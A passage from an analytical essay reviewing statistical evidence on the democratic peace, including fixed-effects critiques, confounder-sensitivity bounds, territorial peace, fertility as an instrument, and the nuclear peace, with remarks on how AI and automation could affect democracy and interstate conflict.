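In 2001, Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon raised the more general objection that pairs of states differ in many unmeasured ways, any of which might explain why some pairs fight. To account for this, they used a fixed-effects model, which gives each pair its own baseline risk. Such a model compares France and Germany as two democracies with the same pair before both were democracies, and never with a different pair such as Chad and Peru. When they applied it to militarized disputes, the peaceful effect of joint democracy disappeared.

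Beck and Katz (2001), in *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bath Water*, replied that the method discards almost all the evidence. Of the 3,078 pairs in the data, 2,877 never had a dispute. The model can fit each of these perfectly by setting the pair's baseline risk close to zero, after which nothing else about the pair affects the estimates. The conclusion about democracy therefore came from the other 201 pairs, 7 per cent of the total.

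They illustrated the problem with an imaginary study of a gene and a cancer. Over five years, 10 per cent of people without the gene and 50 per cent of people with it develop the cancer. A fixed-effects model leaves out everyone who stays healthy and compares only the people who fell ill, with and without the gene. It would probably show no link, although the gene plainly matters.

The analogy is persuasive about the lost evidence, but it makes the original studies look stronger than they are because it leaves out reverse causation. A country may become democratic because it is at peace, whereas nobody acquires a gene because they are healthy. Green, Kim and Yoon argued that a pair of countries that has always been both democratic and peaceful cannot show which feature explains the other, since its baseline risk of conflict is unknown. Beck and Katz accept that unmeasured differences can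 be a serious problem. They prefer models that let pairs vary in how prone they are to conflict without giving each one a separate constant, or that allow for some pairs never fighting. A null result from 201 pairs is weak evidence that democracy has no effect on conflict. But most of the evidence that it reduces conflict comes from comparing different pairs, and unmeasured differences bias those comparisons most.

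Pairs also overlap. France's relations with Germany and with Italy are separate rows in a dataset, although the same French government decides both. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* (2007) reanalyzed the data to allow for this kind of dependence, and the variables associated with Kant's theory lost most of their statistical power. Higher joint democracy still went with a lower probability of disputes, but it did very little to help predict them. Both can be true because almost all pairs that are not jointly democratic also stay at peace in any given year, so knowing that a pair belongs to that group gives little idea of whether it will fight.

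### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Critics can always propose another confounder, so *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (Imai and Lo, 2021) examines how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the whole pattern. It uses data on 186 countries from 1950 to 1992, the same data Gartzke used for his capitalist-peace argument.

Their method starts from the relative risk, which here is the rate at which other pairs fight divided by the rate at which democratic pairs fight. In the invented example about borders, other pairs fought in 16 per cent of cases and democratic pairs in 4 per cent, so the relative risk was 4. Unsettled borders explained all of it because they had two strong links:

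- A, the link with regime type: 80 per cent of the other pairs had unsettled borders, against 20 per cent of the democratic pairs, so A = 4.
- B, the link with conflict: 20 per cent of pairs with unsettled borders fought and no pairs with settled borders did, so B is infinite.

The statistician Jerome Cornfield worked out how strong such links must be during the 1950s debate over smoking and lung cancer, and Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele later added a stricter requirement. If R is the observed relative risk, a confounder can explain all of it only if it meets both of these conditions:

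1. A ≥ R and B ≥ R.
2. The larger of A and B is at least R + √(R × (R − 1)).

Unsettled borders pass. Both links are at least 4, and the larger one exceeds 4 + √12, or about 7.5.

For war, Imai and Lo's relative risk is 47. To account for all of it, a confounder would need links of at least 47 each, with at least one reaching 47 + √(47 × 46), or about 93.5. Meeting these minimums may not be enough. A confounder with links of A and B can create a relative risk of at most A × B ÷ (A + B − 1), so links of 47 and 93.5 could produce at most about 31.5. Two links of 93.5 could produce the full 47.

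The figure of 47 applies only to war, and only under one of the two main definitions of joint democracy that Imai and Lo took from work by Gartzke and by Lars-Erik Cederman. The figures for conflicts short of war are far lower.

| Outcome | Definition of joint democracy | Relative risk, needed on both links | Needed on at least one link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any militarized dispute | Gartzke | 2.38 | 4.2 |
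| Any militarized dispute | Cederman | 2.55 | 4.5 |
| Deadly dispute | Gartzke | 7.35 | 14.2 |
| Deadly dispute | Cederman | 2.71 | 4.9 |
| War | Gartzke | Infinite (no wars between democracies) | No finite value |
| War | Cederman | 47 | 93.5 |

Imai and Lo then measured six factors that might explain the pattern: financial openness, trade dependence, national income, shared borders, similar foreign-policy interests and capitalism. In their analysis, no factor met the conditions in any of the 36 comparisons, which covered three outcomes and two definitions of democracy. Two further definitions gave the same result.

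They also tested whether either state in a pair had a defensive alliance with a great power. This factor's link to conflict was below 1.4, but the smallest relative risk it had to explain was 2.14. That only partly answers Farber and Gowa, because being protected by a great power is different from sharing an enemy. The measure of similar interests is closer to their argument, and it was also too weak.

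Imai and Lo also repeated the comparisons within each decade and each region. Four cases met the conditions: financial openness in the 1980s, national income in North America, trade dependence in the Middle East and similar interests in South America. All four concern disputes of any severity, and in each the relative risk was below 1.4, so there was only a weak association to explain. The pattern was reversed in some subsets. Under Cederman's definition, democratic pairs in Africa and in the Middle East had disputes at nearly twice the rate of other pairs there.

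Imai and Lo conclude that the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Robustness here means how large a confounder would have to be to account for the link. The comparison uses relative risks, and smokers in the classic studies had about nine times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers. The result does not mean that the evidence for the democratic peace is five times as good, because the cancer studies included far more cases.

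There are so few wars between democracies that one event can greatly change the relative risk. Suppose democratic pairs fought one war in 50,000 pair-years (one pair observed for one year), and other pairs fought 94 in 100,000. The relative risk would be 47. A second war between democracies would halve it to 23.5. If the first war were the only one and researchers decided that one side was not a democracy, the relative risk would be infinite. The real data are similarly sensitive. Under Gartzke's definition there were no wars between democracies, and under Cederman's they all fell in the 1970s, when the relative risk was only 6.8.

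Imai and Lo's main claim is also slightly too strong as worded. They write that a confounder would have to be 47 times more prevalent in democratic pairs than in others to explain the difference in conflict. Suppose, for example, that some protective factor is present in 98 per cent of democratic pairs and 6 per cent of others, which makes it only 16 times as common. Suppose also that pairs with it never fight and pairs without it fight at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year. Democratic pairs would then fight at a rate of 0.002 per cent and others at 0.094 per cent, a relative risk of 47, even if democracy itself had no effect. The relative risk depends on how much more often the other pairs lack protection, which here is 94 per cent against 2 per cent. Still, a factor that protects 98 per cent of democratic pairs and so few others would be a remarkable discovery.

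Several weaker factors could together explain the peace between democracies even if none could alone, and Imai and Lo mostly tested possible factors one at a time, each as simply present or absent. Suppose that only pairs of states lacking both of two protections ever fight, and that lacking each one is seven times as common among pairs that are not both democracies. Lacking both could then be 49 times as common among those pairs. Imai and Lo also left out how long a pair had already been at peace, which matters if peace helps to produce democracy, as it might where borders are settled. Some studies that use instrumental variables (outside influences on democracy that should not affect war directly) find that democracy has no peaceful effect. The data also end in 1992, so they cover almost only the Cold War, when nuclear weapons are another possible explanation for the absence of war between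 major powers.

A single overlooked factor of ordinary strength is unlikely to explain why democracies have not gone to war with each other. A moderately strong one could explain why lesser disputes between them are rarer. This matters for AI because an intrusion by an AI agent or a clash between drones would be more likely to begin as a lesser dispute than as a war.

### Being democratic or being alike

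Two democracies are also similar to each other, and that similarity might be what keeps the peace. *An interactive model of democratic peace* (Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2021) separates similarity from democracy by calculating the average of each pair's democracy scores and the difference between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, states that score 0.9 and 0.5 have an average of 0.7 and a difference of 0.4. Two states that both score 0.1 have a difference of 0 but an average of only 0.1.

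Pairs of countries with a higher average level of democracy were less likely to have a fatal militarized dispute. Having similar political systems was not enough for peace, so two autocracies gain no general protection from being alike. Pairs with quite different systems could also be peaceful if their average was high. The risk therefore varies along a gradual scale instead of dividing sharply between democratic pairs and all others, and the effect of a change in one country depends on how democratic the other is.

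Democracy is also a bundle of institutions, and some may matter more than others. *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* (Hegre et al., 2020) links the peace to civil society, the associations through which citizens organise and press their leaders. The result holds after controlling for the capitalist explanation and for territorial settlement. If this is right, a country that still holds elections but has suppressed its independent organisations may be a less safe neighbour than its formal institutions suggest.

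### The United States, China and a democratic lead in AI

The United States and China are not both democracies, so the democratic peace does not predict peace between them. It does not predict war either, since most mixed pairs never fight. Altman and colleagues' gradual scale gives little more reason to expect peace, because if one state scores close to 0, the pair's average cannot rise much above 0.5, however democratic the other is. Trade may not make up for this if, as Ito's result suggests, its link with peace depends on both partners being democracies.

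The finding is more relevant to relations among the democracies that develop or buy advanced AI. If the United States moved far ahead of Britain, France or Japan, the record gives some reason to expect that its disagreements with them would stay peaceful. But no democracy in the data gained the kind of advantage over its allies that some people expect from AI. The finding would also no longer apply if the leading country stopped being a democracy.

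Some people in the AI industry argue that democracies should lead in AI because this would make the world more peaceful. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, describes a version that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put forward in October 2024. Democracies would first secure a lead in AI, use its military power to deter autocracies, and offer them a share of its benefits in return for non-aggression. AI would then help people in autocracies get round censorship and become better informed, until they brought about democratic reforms themselves. Corr presents this as a way to democratise China peacefully, and considers the combination of rewards and democratisation new.

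The statistics support only the last stage of this plan, and only if it succeeds. Until then, the leading democracies and China would still be mixed pairs. Any peace between them would depend on deterrence and the bargain over benefits, and an autocratic coalition with a similar lead could make the same threats and offers.

The offer to share benefits could ease the fear that leads to preventive war, but the coalition could withdraw the offer more easily as its lead grew. The final stage makes this worse from Beijing's point of view. Patell and Guest proposed promising rivals that they would survive, whereas the stated hope of this plan is that the rival's political system will end. Chinese citizens would bring about the reforms, not an invading army, but leaders who expect to lose power may not care much about the difference. They could reasonably see the first stage as the beginning of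 their removal and act while they still had the means.

A defender could reply that some country will probably lead, and that a dominant democracy would be less dangerous than a dominant autocracy. That may be true, and there are reasons besides war to prefer a dominant democracy, such as the protection of civil liberties. As a claim about war, though, it depends on how democracies treat non-democracies. Maoz and Abdolali's results give it limited support, since democracies started disputes as often as other states but escalated them less. Those democracies mostly faced opponents that could retaliate, and a coalition with a decisive lead in AI might not.

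## Whether democracy brings peace or peace brings democracy

Democracy might keep neighbouring countries at peace, or peace might have allowed them to become democracies. Either explanation would produce much the same statistics. If the second is right, promoting democracy will do little to prevent war unless governments first settle the disputes that make countries feel threatened.

### How a threatened border can centralise power

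Thompson (1996), in *Democracy and peace*, argued that the early democracies emerged and survived largely because it was already settled which state would dominate their regions. These countries took little part in contests for regional leadership or territory, so they had less reason to attack their neighbours, democratic or not.

Gibler (2012), in *The Territorial Peace*, applies the argument to land borders. India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly over Kashmir since 1947, although in Gibler's view the land has few resources and gives neither side an overwhelming strategic advantage. He argues that Kashmir matters because people fear that a neighbouring army will occupy their homeland. That fear pushes other political issues aside. People look to their leader for protection, and opposition politicians rally to the leader too. The government recruits a large army, which it can also use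 against its own citizens, and the leader uses the period of unusual support to gain lasting executive power. Gibler regards Pakistan's army-backed governments as the typical result and democratic India as a rare exception.

Gibler describes a country as having territorial peace when its neighbours do not threaten its territory. Its leader then has a weaker case for emergency powers and more freedom to choose which foreign disputes to pursue. Gibler thinks this explains why democracies tend to negotiate compromises and win the wars they choose to fight, while other scholars credit both tendencies to democratic institutions.

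Like India, South Korea and Taiwan are hard to reconcile with the theory, since both became democracies while neighbours threatened to take them over. But the theory only has to hold as a tendency, and it identifies a plausible confounder that most statistical work has overlooked. Imai and Lo found that sharing a border could not explain the peace between democracies, but they did not test whether having a settled border could.

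### Borders before ballots

The percentages in the invented example of 100 pairs of neighbours don't show whether settled borders led to democracy or the reverse. Several researchers have looked at which came first in real cases.

Gibler and Tir (2010), in *Settled Borders and Regime Type*, examined countries that peacefully transferred territory from one to the other. They suspected that earlier studies had found little sign of peace leading to democracy because those studies counted any absence of fighting as peace. Armed rivals can go years without fighting and still fear each other, but a border that both governments accept removes the reason for that fear. After peaceful transfers, countries reduced their armed forces and became more democratic. Gibler and Tir also report that a country's regime type did not explain whether it took part in a transfer. If democracies had arranged most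 of the transfers, the later growth of democracy would be much weaker evidence that peace leads to democracy.

The replication data for a related study, *Democratization and International Border Agreements*, cover 1919 to 2006. States that settled all their borders became more democratic, and even one unsettled border was enough to prevent much progress. However, settling borders did not significantly affect whether states changed to a democratic regime, so it may do more to liberalize autocracies than to replace them. Karreth, Tir and Gibler argue in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals* that a threat to territory can also help return a democracy to autocracy, even when nobody is fighting over the territory, because the threat strengthens the executive and justifies a large army.

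*Democracy and the Settlement of International Borders, 1919 to 2001* (Gibler and Owsiak, 2018) found little evidence for one possible defence of the democratic peace, that democracies are better at settling borders. Democracies were no more likely than other states to settle their borders or to keep them settled, and two neighbours were rarely both democracies before their first border agreement. An earlier version of the study found better predictors: whether international law favoured one side's claim, whether the two states were allies, and how much the border mattered to them. Andrew Owsiak and John Vasquez, who directly compared the timing of the two events, also found that neighbours usually settled their borders before both became democracies.

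The finding about which came first is weaker than it sounds, because pairs of democracies were scarce for most of the period. If only 10 per cent of neighbouring pairs were jointly democratic in a typical year, joint democracy would precede only about 10 per cent of settlements even if regime type made no difference. The comparison of rates is better evidence because it accounts for this scarcity.

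Gibler and Owsiak also found that democracies were no more peaceful than other states in years when their borders were settled. This is the most damaging result for the democratic peace theory, because it suggests democracy does nothing more to prevent conflict once neighbours have agreed on their border. But neighbours with settled borders seldom fight whatever their regime type, so a modest benefit from democracy would be hard to detect among them.

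Great powers may be responsible for both settled borders and democracy. In *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes*, McDonald (2015) argues that the peace among democracies after the First World War came from settlements imposed by great powers rather than from domestic institutions. These settlements created states, placed them under a leading power and influenced how they were governed. After 1945 the United States protected much of western Europe, supported its democracies and discouraged its old territorial quarrels. Borders there could therefore have been settled before democracy took hold without causing it.

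### Do countries become less democratic before they fight?

Mousseau and Shi (1999), in *A Test for Reverse Causality in the Democratic Peace Relationship*, looked for evidence that war shapes regime type. They reasoned that only regime changes before a war could explain the peace between democracies, because researchers record each country's regime as it was when the war began. Governments restrict freedoms once they are fighting, but not always in ways that change their scores in Polity III, the dataset of political institutions that most such studies used. During the Second World War, the United States interned citizens of Japanese descent and British leaders postponed elections, and neither measure changed the country's score.

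Mousseau and Shi also doubted that wars generally result in autocracy. Germany, Japan and Argentina became democracies after losing wars, and the number of democracies has grown despite two centuries of fighting. *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics* (1999) treats democracy and war as influencing each other across the whole international system, and Mousseau and Shi cite it as evidence that war has helped democracy spread.

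They therefore focused on the years just before a war, when a government preparing to fight might weaken the legislature or silence its opponents. Their sample contained 113 cases between 1816 and 1992 in which a country fought a neighbour or a major power and lost at least 1,000 people in battle. They followed each country's democracy score, on a scale from −10 to +10, for up to 20 years before and after the war. For each case, they estimated whether the score had shifted three years before the war began, after allowing for its long-term trend.

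The democracy score fell significantly in only 10 cases, rose in 16, and showed no significant change in the other 87. Measuring from one year before the war gave 9 significant falls, and measuring from five years before gave 12. Among the 22 cases that involved established democracies, only Turkey fell below the threshold for a democracy, before the 1974 war over Cyprus. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that democracies seem peaceful only because they stop being democracies before they go to war.

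This test largely cannot detect the kind of reverse causation Gibler proposes. War is usually the last stage of a long quarrel, and the threat may have centralised power decades earlier or prevented democracy from developing at all. If a hostile neighbour kept a country autocratic for forty years, its score would not change, and Mousseau and Shi would count it as showing no effect. They also left out wars that began within ten years of a country's independence, because they needed a record of its earlier institutions. This excluded both Koreas in the Korean War and Israel in the 1948 war. A threat was most likely to shape institutions in new countries like these. Mousseau and Shi accept that a dangerous neighbourhood may make stable democracy less likely, but they think researchers should measure the danger and control for it.

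Reiter (2017), in *Is Democracy a Cause of Peace?*, reviewed the wider debate and concluded that democracy causes peace between democracies. The Democracy Action Lab reached a similar judgement. Reiter wrote before Gibler and Owsiak published their work on border settlement, and so could not consider the strongest evidence that something other than democracy explains why democracies have settled borders.

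### Why the same data support both sides

Mousseau and Shi's advice to control for danger is sound only if regime type does not affect danger. Chiba and Gartzke (2021), in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*, explain why this problem has kept researchers with nearly identical data from agreeing. Suppose the link between democracy and peace disappears once a researcher controls for how similar two countries' foreign-policy interests are. If shared interests lead countries to adopt similar regimes, as Gartzke had argued, then shared interests are a confounder and the researcher was right to control for them. But if John Oneal and Bruce Russett were right that democracy brings countries' interests closer together, the control leaves out one of the ways democracy keeps the peace.

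The two sides can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the cause. Unmeasured factors are a further problem. Green, Kim and Yoon compared each pair of countries with its own past, but this controls only for factors that stay constant over time.

### Birth rates as a substitute for a coin toss

Assigning regimes to countries at random would avoid these problems. Chiba and Gartzke looked for the nearest substitute, an instrumental variable. This is an outside influence that makes some countries more likely to be democracies and affects conflict only through democracy. Both conditions must hold, but researchers can fully test only the first with statistics.

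In this invented example, 70 of 100 countries with low birth rates are democracies, compared with 30 of 100 countries with high birth rates. The countries with low birth rates start disputes in 2.4 per cent of years, and those with high birth rates in 2.0 per cent. If birth rates affect disputes only by changing regimes, the extra 0.4 percentage points must come from the 40 extra democracies, which are 0.4 of the group. Democracy would then raise the yearly risk of starting a dispute by 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 percentage point in the countries whose regime depended on their birth rate.

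Now suppose that low birth rates also raise the risk by 0.6 points through a second route that doesn't involve democracy. Democracy's contribution to the gap would then be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, and its effect would be −0.2 ÷ 0.4 = −0.5 points. A second route of moderate size would therefore be enough to make democracy a cause of peace, even though it had appeared to cause conflict.

Chiba and Gartzke used a country's fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime, to predict its regime. They argue that smaller families free women to study, earn and take part in politics, and leave more money to educate each child, both of which help democracy to develop. Their data cover pairs of countries from 1960 to 2010 that shared a land border or had less than 400 miles of water between them. Each pair appears twice a year, once with each country as the possible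 challenger, which gives 34,312 observations. The challenger started a militarized dispute in 2.3 per cent of them. Separating challenger from target let Chiba and Gartzke predict each country's regime from its own fertility rate, which earlier studies of this kind had handled badly.

They estimated the model in the usual way, then again with fertility as an instrument to correct for hidden causes of both democracy and peace. Their coefficients imply roughly these rates of starting disputes, relative to a non-democracy facing another non-democracy.

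| Challenger and target | Usual method | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Non-democracy against non-democracy | 1 | 1 |
| Non-democracy against democracy | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Democracy against non-democracy | 1.14 | 3.32 |
| Democracy against democracy | 0.73 | 1.70 |

With the usual method, democracies start disputes with other democracies at about half the rate that non-democracies do (0.73 against 1.43), which is consistent with the democratic peace. With the instrument, their rate is about 60 per cent higher than that of non-democracies (1.70 against 1.06). Chiba and Gartzke attribute the reversal to hidden factors that make countries both more democratic and less aggressive. Settled borders might be one such factor, but they cannot tell from the model which factors are responsible.

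They conclude that joint democracy does not bring peace, and that democracies are more likely than other states to attack democracies. But the last column also shows democracies attacking other democracies at about half the rate at which they attack non-democracies (1.70 against 3.32), which favours the older theory. That difference is uncertain, because the estimated effect of the target's regime is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the estimates are compatible with some special restraint between democracies. The largest change is in the general belligerence of democracies, which more than triples towards non-democracies. Maoz and Abdolali found nothing like this in the raw record, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether fertility is a good instrument.

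### Could birth rates affect conflict in another way?

High fertility can produce a large generation of young men, which some researchers link to conflict. Chiba and Gartzke discuss a study that found population growth makes states more likely to start conflicts, but only if the states are democracies. They take this as a sign that demographic pressure works through regime type. It looks more like a violation of their assumption, because it describes births affecting conflict in countries that are already democracies. But such an effect would make low-fertility countries more peaceful and push the estimates towards a peaceful effect of democracy, so it cannot explain why Chiba and Gartzke found the opposite.

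Low fertility should also go with fewer disputes if smaller families gave women more influence over foreign policy and women preferred peace. Chiba and Gartzke tested one form of this influence by checking whether low-fertility countries were more likely to have a female leader. They found no link after controlling for regime type, but women led in only 2.87 per cent of the cases, so any link would be hard to detect.

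Chiba and Gartzke's result could be explained away only if low fertility went with more conflict for some reason other than democracy. War itself could be that reason, because it can change birth rates. Svallfors (2025), in *Gender Equality and Armed Conflict*, reviews evidence that fighting sometimes lowers them by delaying marriages and separating couples, and sometimes raises them, for example when parents who lose a child have more children. Chiba and Gartzke checked whether recent disputes predicted fertility and found almost no relationship. A dispute in the previous year was associated with an estimated fall of 0.012 children per woman, and the margin of error extended only to a fall of about 0.06. The average gap between democracies and non-democracies was more than two children. Ordinary disputes therefore seem unlikely to explain the result, but most of them kill few people or none,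 and a major war could affect fertility much more.

Military capacity is another possible explanation. Countries with smaller, better-educated generations may find it easier to build modern armed forces and use them abroad. Chiba and Gartzke control for national income and relative military strength, which should account for much of this, but education could matter in ways those measures don't capture.

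Their most direct test uses countries whose regime did not seem to depend on fertility: democracies with high birth rates and non-democracies with low ones, such as China after 1975. If fertility affected conflict other than through regime type, the link between fertility and conflict should still appear among these countries, but it disappeared. However, the test leaves out much of the data, so it could have missed a real link.

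Fertility also predicts democracy less strongly than Chiba and Gartzke suggest. Its coefficient is about 3.2 times its standard error. The square of that ratio is about 10, the value below which economists commonly worry that an instrument in simpler models may be too weak to trust. However, the results held when Chiba and Gartzke changed the threshold for a democracy, removed China, or added non-neighbouring countries from the same region.

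Even a perfect instrument would show the effect of democracy only where falling birth rates made the difference between democracy and autocracy, so the result would not apply to a democracy created by foreign occupation or a lost war. The study also counts any militarized dispute, including threats and shows of force, so it cannot establish that democracies are more likely to go to war with each other. The paper is still a 2021 draft, and Chiba's *Publications* page lists no journal version. It gives good reason to doubt that ordinary statistical controls have isolated the effect of democracy, but much less reason to believe that democracy makes countries three times as aggressive.

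### Suffrage, close elections and assassinations

Other researchers have studied events that change who holds power but leave most of a country's circumstances unchanged. *The Suffragist Peace* (Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2020) studied the extension of the vote to women, using survey experiments and records of conflict between states. Women in the experiments generally supported the use of force less than men did, and the records showed that democracies in which women could vote were more peaceful, both towards each other and in general. This could explain why Farber and Gowa found no significant peace between democracies before 1914, when very few countries allowed women to vote in national elections.

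This design tests only the effect of who votes, which is one of several differences between a democracy and an autocracy. Governments also did not extend the vote at random times. Von Knebel (2026) notes in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of how automation could affect democracy, that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Countries may have been more peaceful afterwards because they were exhausted or because the peace treaty had settled the dispute. Chiba and Gartzke's data cannot resolve this, since women could already vote in nearly every democracy by 1960.

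The outcome of a very close election is closer to random, so countries where the right narrowly won should otherwise resemble those where the left narrowly won. *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019) compared the two groups and found that states became more aggressive when the right won. This comparison identifies the effect of who wins in an evenly divided country, but it cannot measure the effect of holding elections, because every country in it held one. It does show that democracies with similar institutions can behave quite differently depending on who leads them.

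Whether an assassination attempt kills a leader is also largely a matter of luck. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) covers 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat died than after one survived. The deaths had less consistent effects on war. They tended to intensify small conflicts, and some evidence suggests they shortened large ones.

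Jones and Olken's comparison identifies the effect of losing a leader in countries where somebody tried to kill one. Chance decided which autocrats died, and their deaths made democracy more likely. But a leader's death can also affect war directly, because the successor may want different things or a rival may see an opportunity to attack. This makes the deaths a poor instrument for democracy, since the comparison can't separate these direct effects from any effect of the democracy that followed.

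None of these events isolates the effect of being a democracy rather than an autocracy. Studies of suffrage and close elections show how power works within a regime, and assassinations change the leader and the regime together. The evidence that democracy itself causes peace still comes mainly from comparisons between countries.

### When rulers need fewer citizens

AI may add a new confounder by changing both how countries are governed and how easily they go to war. Von Knebel argues that modern democracy spread partly because rulers needed citizens as soldiers for mass armies, taxpayers to fund wars and educated workers for industry, and granted them political rights in return. Automated weapons would reduce the need for soldiers, and AI that does skilled work would reduce the need for workers. Cheaper surveillance would make protest easier to suppress. Rulers might then see elections as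 a burden that brings them no benefit.

Von Knebel compares this possible future with the Gulf monarchies, whose rulers live on oil revenue and provide public services without sharing power. Data and computing power could play the same role as oil if a few owners controlled them. Whether they resemble oil in this way is disputed, and forecasts of AI's effect on inequality also differ. Rulers might still depend on taxpayers, and they would again have reason to fear their own people if cheap autonomous weapons spread to groups outside the state. Von Knebel's paper is a review of existing research, so it can show that the danger is plausible but not how likely it is.

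The United States ended conscription in 1973 and many European democracies later did the same, yet their citizens kept the vote. This counts against the military half of the argument, because it shows that institutions can outlast the bargain that created them. But those governments still needed their citizens' labour and taxes, and no large industrial country has yet tried to do without both.

Von Knebel and Gibler also differ on mass armies, which Von Knebel treats as a source of bargaining power for citizens and Gibler treats as a source of power for the leader. On either account, automated forces could favour rulers, who could use them for repression without making concessions to the people who would otherwise have served.

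If automation weakened democracy and also made war less deadly for soldiers, autocracy and conflict could rise together. Researchers would see apparent support for the democratic peace, even if the change of regime had no effect of its own. They could also see misleading evidence against it. Standard datasets record formal institutions, and they left Britain's democracy score unchanged when it postponed elections. A country could therefore keep its score while its leaders came to depend on voters far less. If two such countries fought, researchers would count it as a war between democracies, even though the constraints that were supposed to prevent it had already gone.

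The territorial argument also creates a difficulty for Amodei's plan, in which democracies use a lead in AI to deter China and then hope that its people bring about reform. If outside threats centralise power, deterring China would make that reform less likely, and could also strengthen the executive in the United States. But Gibler's mechanism depends on ordinary people fearing the loss of their homeland, and a rival's lead in AI may not frighten them in the same way. A contest over AI could most easily become a threat of that kind in Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of its own territory.

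## Whether deterrence and military technology explain the peace instead

Fear of nuclear war, rather than democracy, treaties or settled borders, could explain much of the peace since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed political systems and came close to fighting over Berlin and Cuba, yet they never went to war with each other directly. Much of the evidence that democracies rarely fight each other comes from the same decades, so researchers may have credited institutions with a peace that nuclear weapons produced. If so, the most important question about military AI may be whether it weakens the fear of nuclear war.

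### Punishment, denial and second strikes

A state deters an attack by making a potential attacker expect to end up worse off. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, while denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, observes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that denial works only if attacking is also costly. If success would be worth 100 and defences cut its chance to 5 per cent, an attempt is worth 5 on average. A state that spends 10 on each attempt will hold back, whereas one that spends 1 will keep trying. Invading a country is always expensive, but some attacks on computer systems cost very little.

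Deterrence by punishment depends on whether the attacker believes the threat. An attacker that would gain 20 from attacking and lose 100 from retaliation holds back only if it thinks retaliation is more than 20 per cent likely. If it would lose 10,000, a likelihood of just over 0.2 per cent is enough. Nuclear threats can therefore deter even an opponent who doubts that anyone would carry them out.

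These threats work best if a state's weapons would survive a surprise attack. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability, and states seek it by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. Bombers crowded onto exposed airfields weaken deterrence, because they give an enemy a reason to strike first and their owner a reason to use them before they are destroyed.

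In another chapter of that volume, Fearon follows Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon thinks serious conflict is still possible despite nuclear weapons. He compares earlier contests between great powers to wrestling matches, decided by strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

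### Does technology that favours attack cause war?

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that war becomes more likely when technology and geography make it easier to take territory than to hold it. Fearon tested this idea on European history in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997). He measured the offence-defence balance as the value a state expects from attacking minus the value it expects from defending.

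People often confuse the offence-defence balance with the balance of power. If a new kind of tank raises the value of attacking from 4 to 7 for the country that invents it, and the value of defending from 3 to 6, the country becomes much stronger. That changes who would win, but it doesn't make attacking more attractive relative to defending, because the difference between the two is still 1. A claim that AI favours the attacker therefore needs evidence about how AI affects both attack and defence.

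The history does not fit Jervis's argument well. European wars between 1648 and 1789 tended to last for years and wear down both armies, which suggests that defence had the advantage. Between 1815 and 1914 they were more often short and decisive, which suggests that the advantage had shifted to offence. Yet wars were more frequent and, on average, bloodier in the earlier period.

Fearon argues that a strong offence makes war riskier for the people who start it. When defence dominates, a ruler can fight over a border province with little fear of losing the capital. When offence dominates, the same ruler could win everything or be overthrown, so even greedy rulers are reluctant to attack. Two other facts support Jervis. Distance favours the defender, and states that share a border have fought far more often than other states. The major powers have also stayed at peace since they acquired nuclear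 weapons, which favour defence if states can protect them from a first strike.

Institutions may have contributed to the calm of the nineteenth century too. Fearon suggests that European leaders saw how dangerous Napoleon's mass armies had been and may have cooperated to prevent anyone from using that advantage again. A technology that favoured attack would then have coincided with peace because it frightened governments into restraining one another. Technology and institutions would both be part of the same explanation, and a statistical model that treated them as competing explanations would misestimate the effects of both.

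### Testing the nuclear peace

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, used records of militarized disputes between all pairs of states to compare pairs in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. The odds of war were much lower when both states had them, but disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. Rauchhaus also reported support for the stability-instability paradox, the idea that two nuclear states take more risks in small clashes because neither expects the other to start a nuclear war.

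*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) reports that earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. That estimate is implausibly large, and in an account of their replication, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute the exaggeration to a computational error.

The historical record is too short to support any such figure. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, count only 1,115 pair-years between 1954 and 2010 in which both states had nuclear weapons. Suppose that such pairs would ordinarily fight one war in every 1,000 pair-years. Dividing that risk by 2.7 million would leave one war in 2.7 billion pair-years, and nobody could establish a rate that low from 1,115. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, a record this short would have a 33 per cent chance of containing no war. The record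 arguably does contain a war, since the fighting between India and Pakistan around Kargil in 1999 killed more than 1,000 people by Uppsala's count.

Bell and Miller, using methods they considered more appropriate, found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states, and not significantly more or less likely to have small clashes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war, apparently because nuclear states widened their interests and clashed with countries they had not fought before.

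Nuclear weapons may still prevent war. The shortage of cases that discredits the enormous estimate would also make a moderate effect hard to detect. Bell and Miller allow that the weapons may deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. But they point out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, since most are far apart and a war between great powers would be terrible even without nuclear weapons.

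### Endangered states seek the bomb

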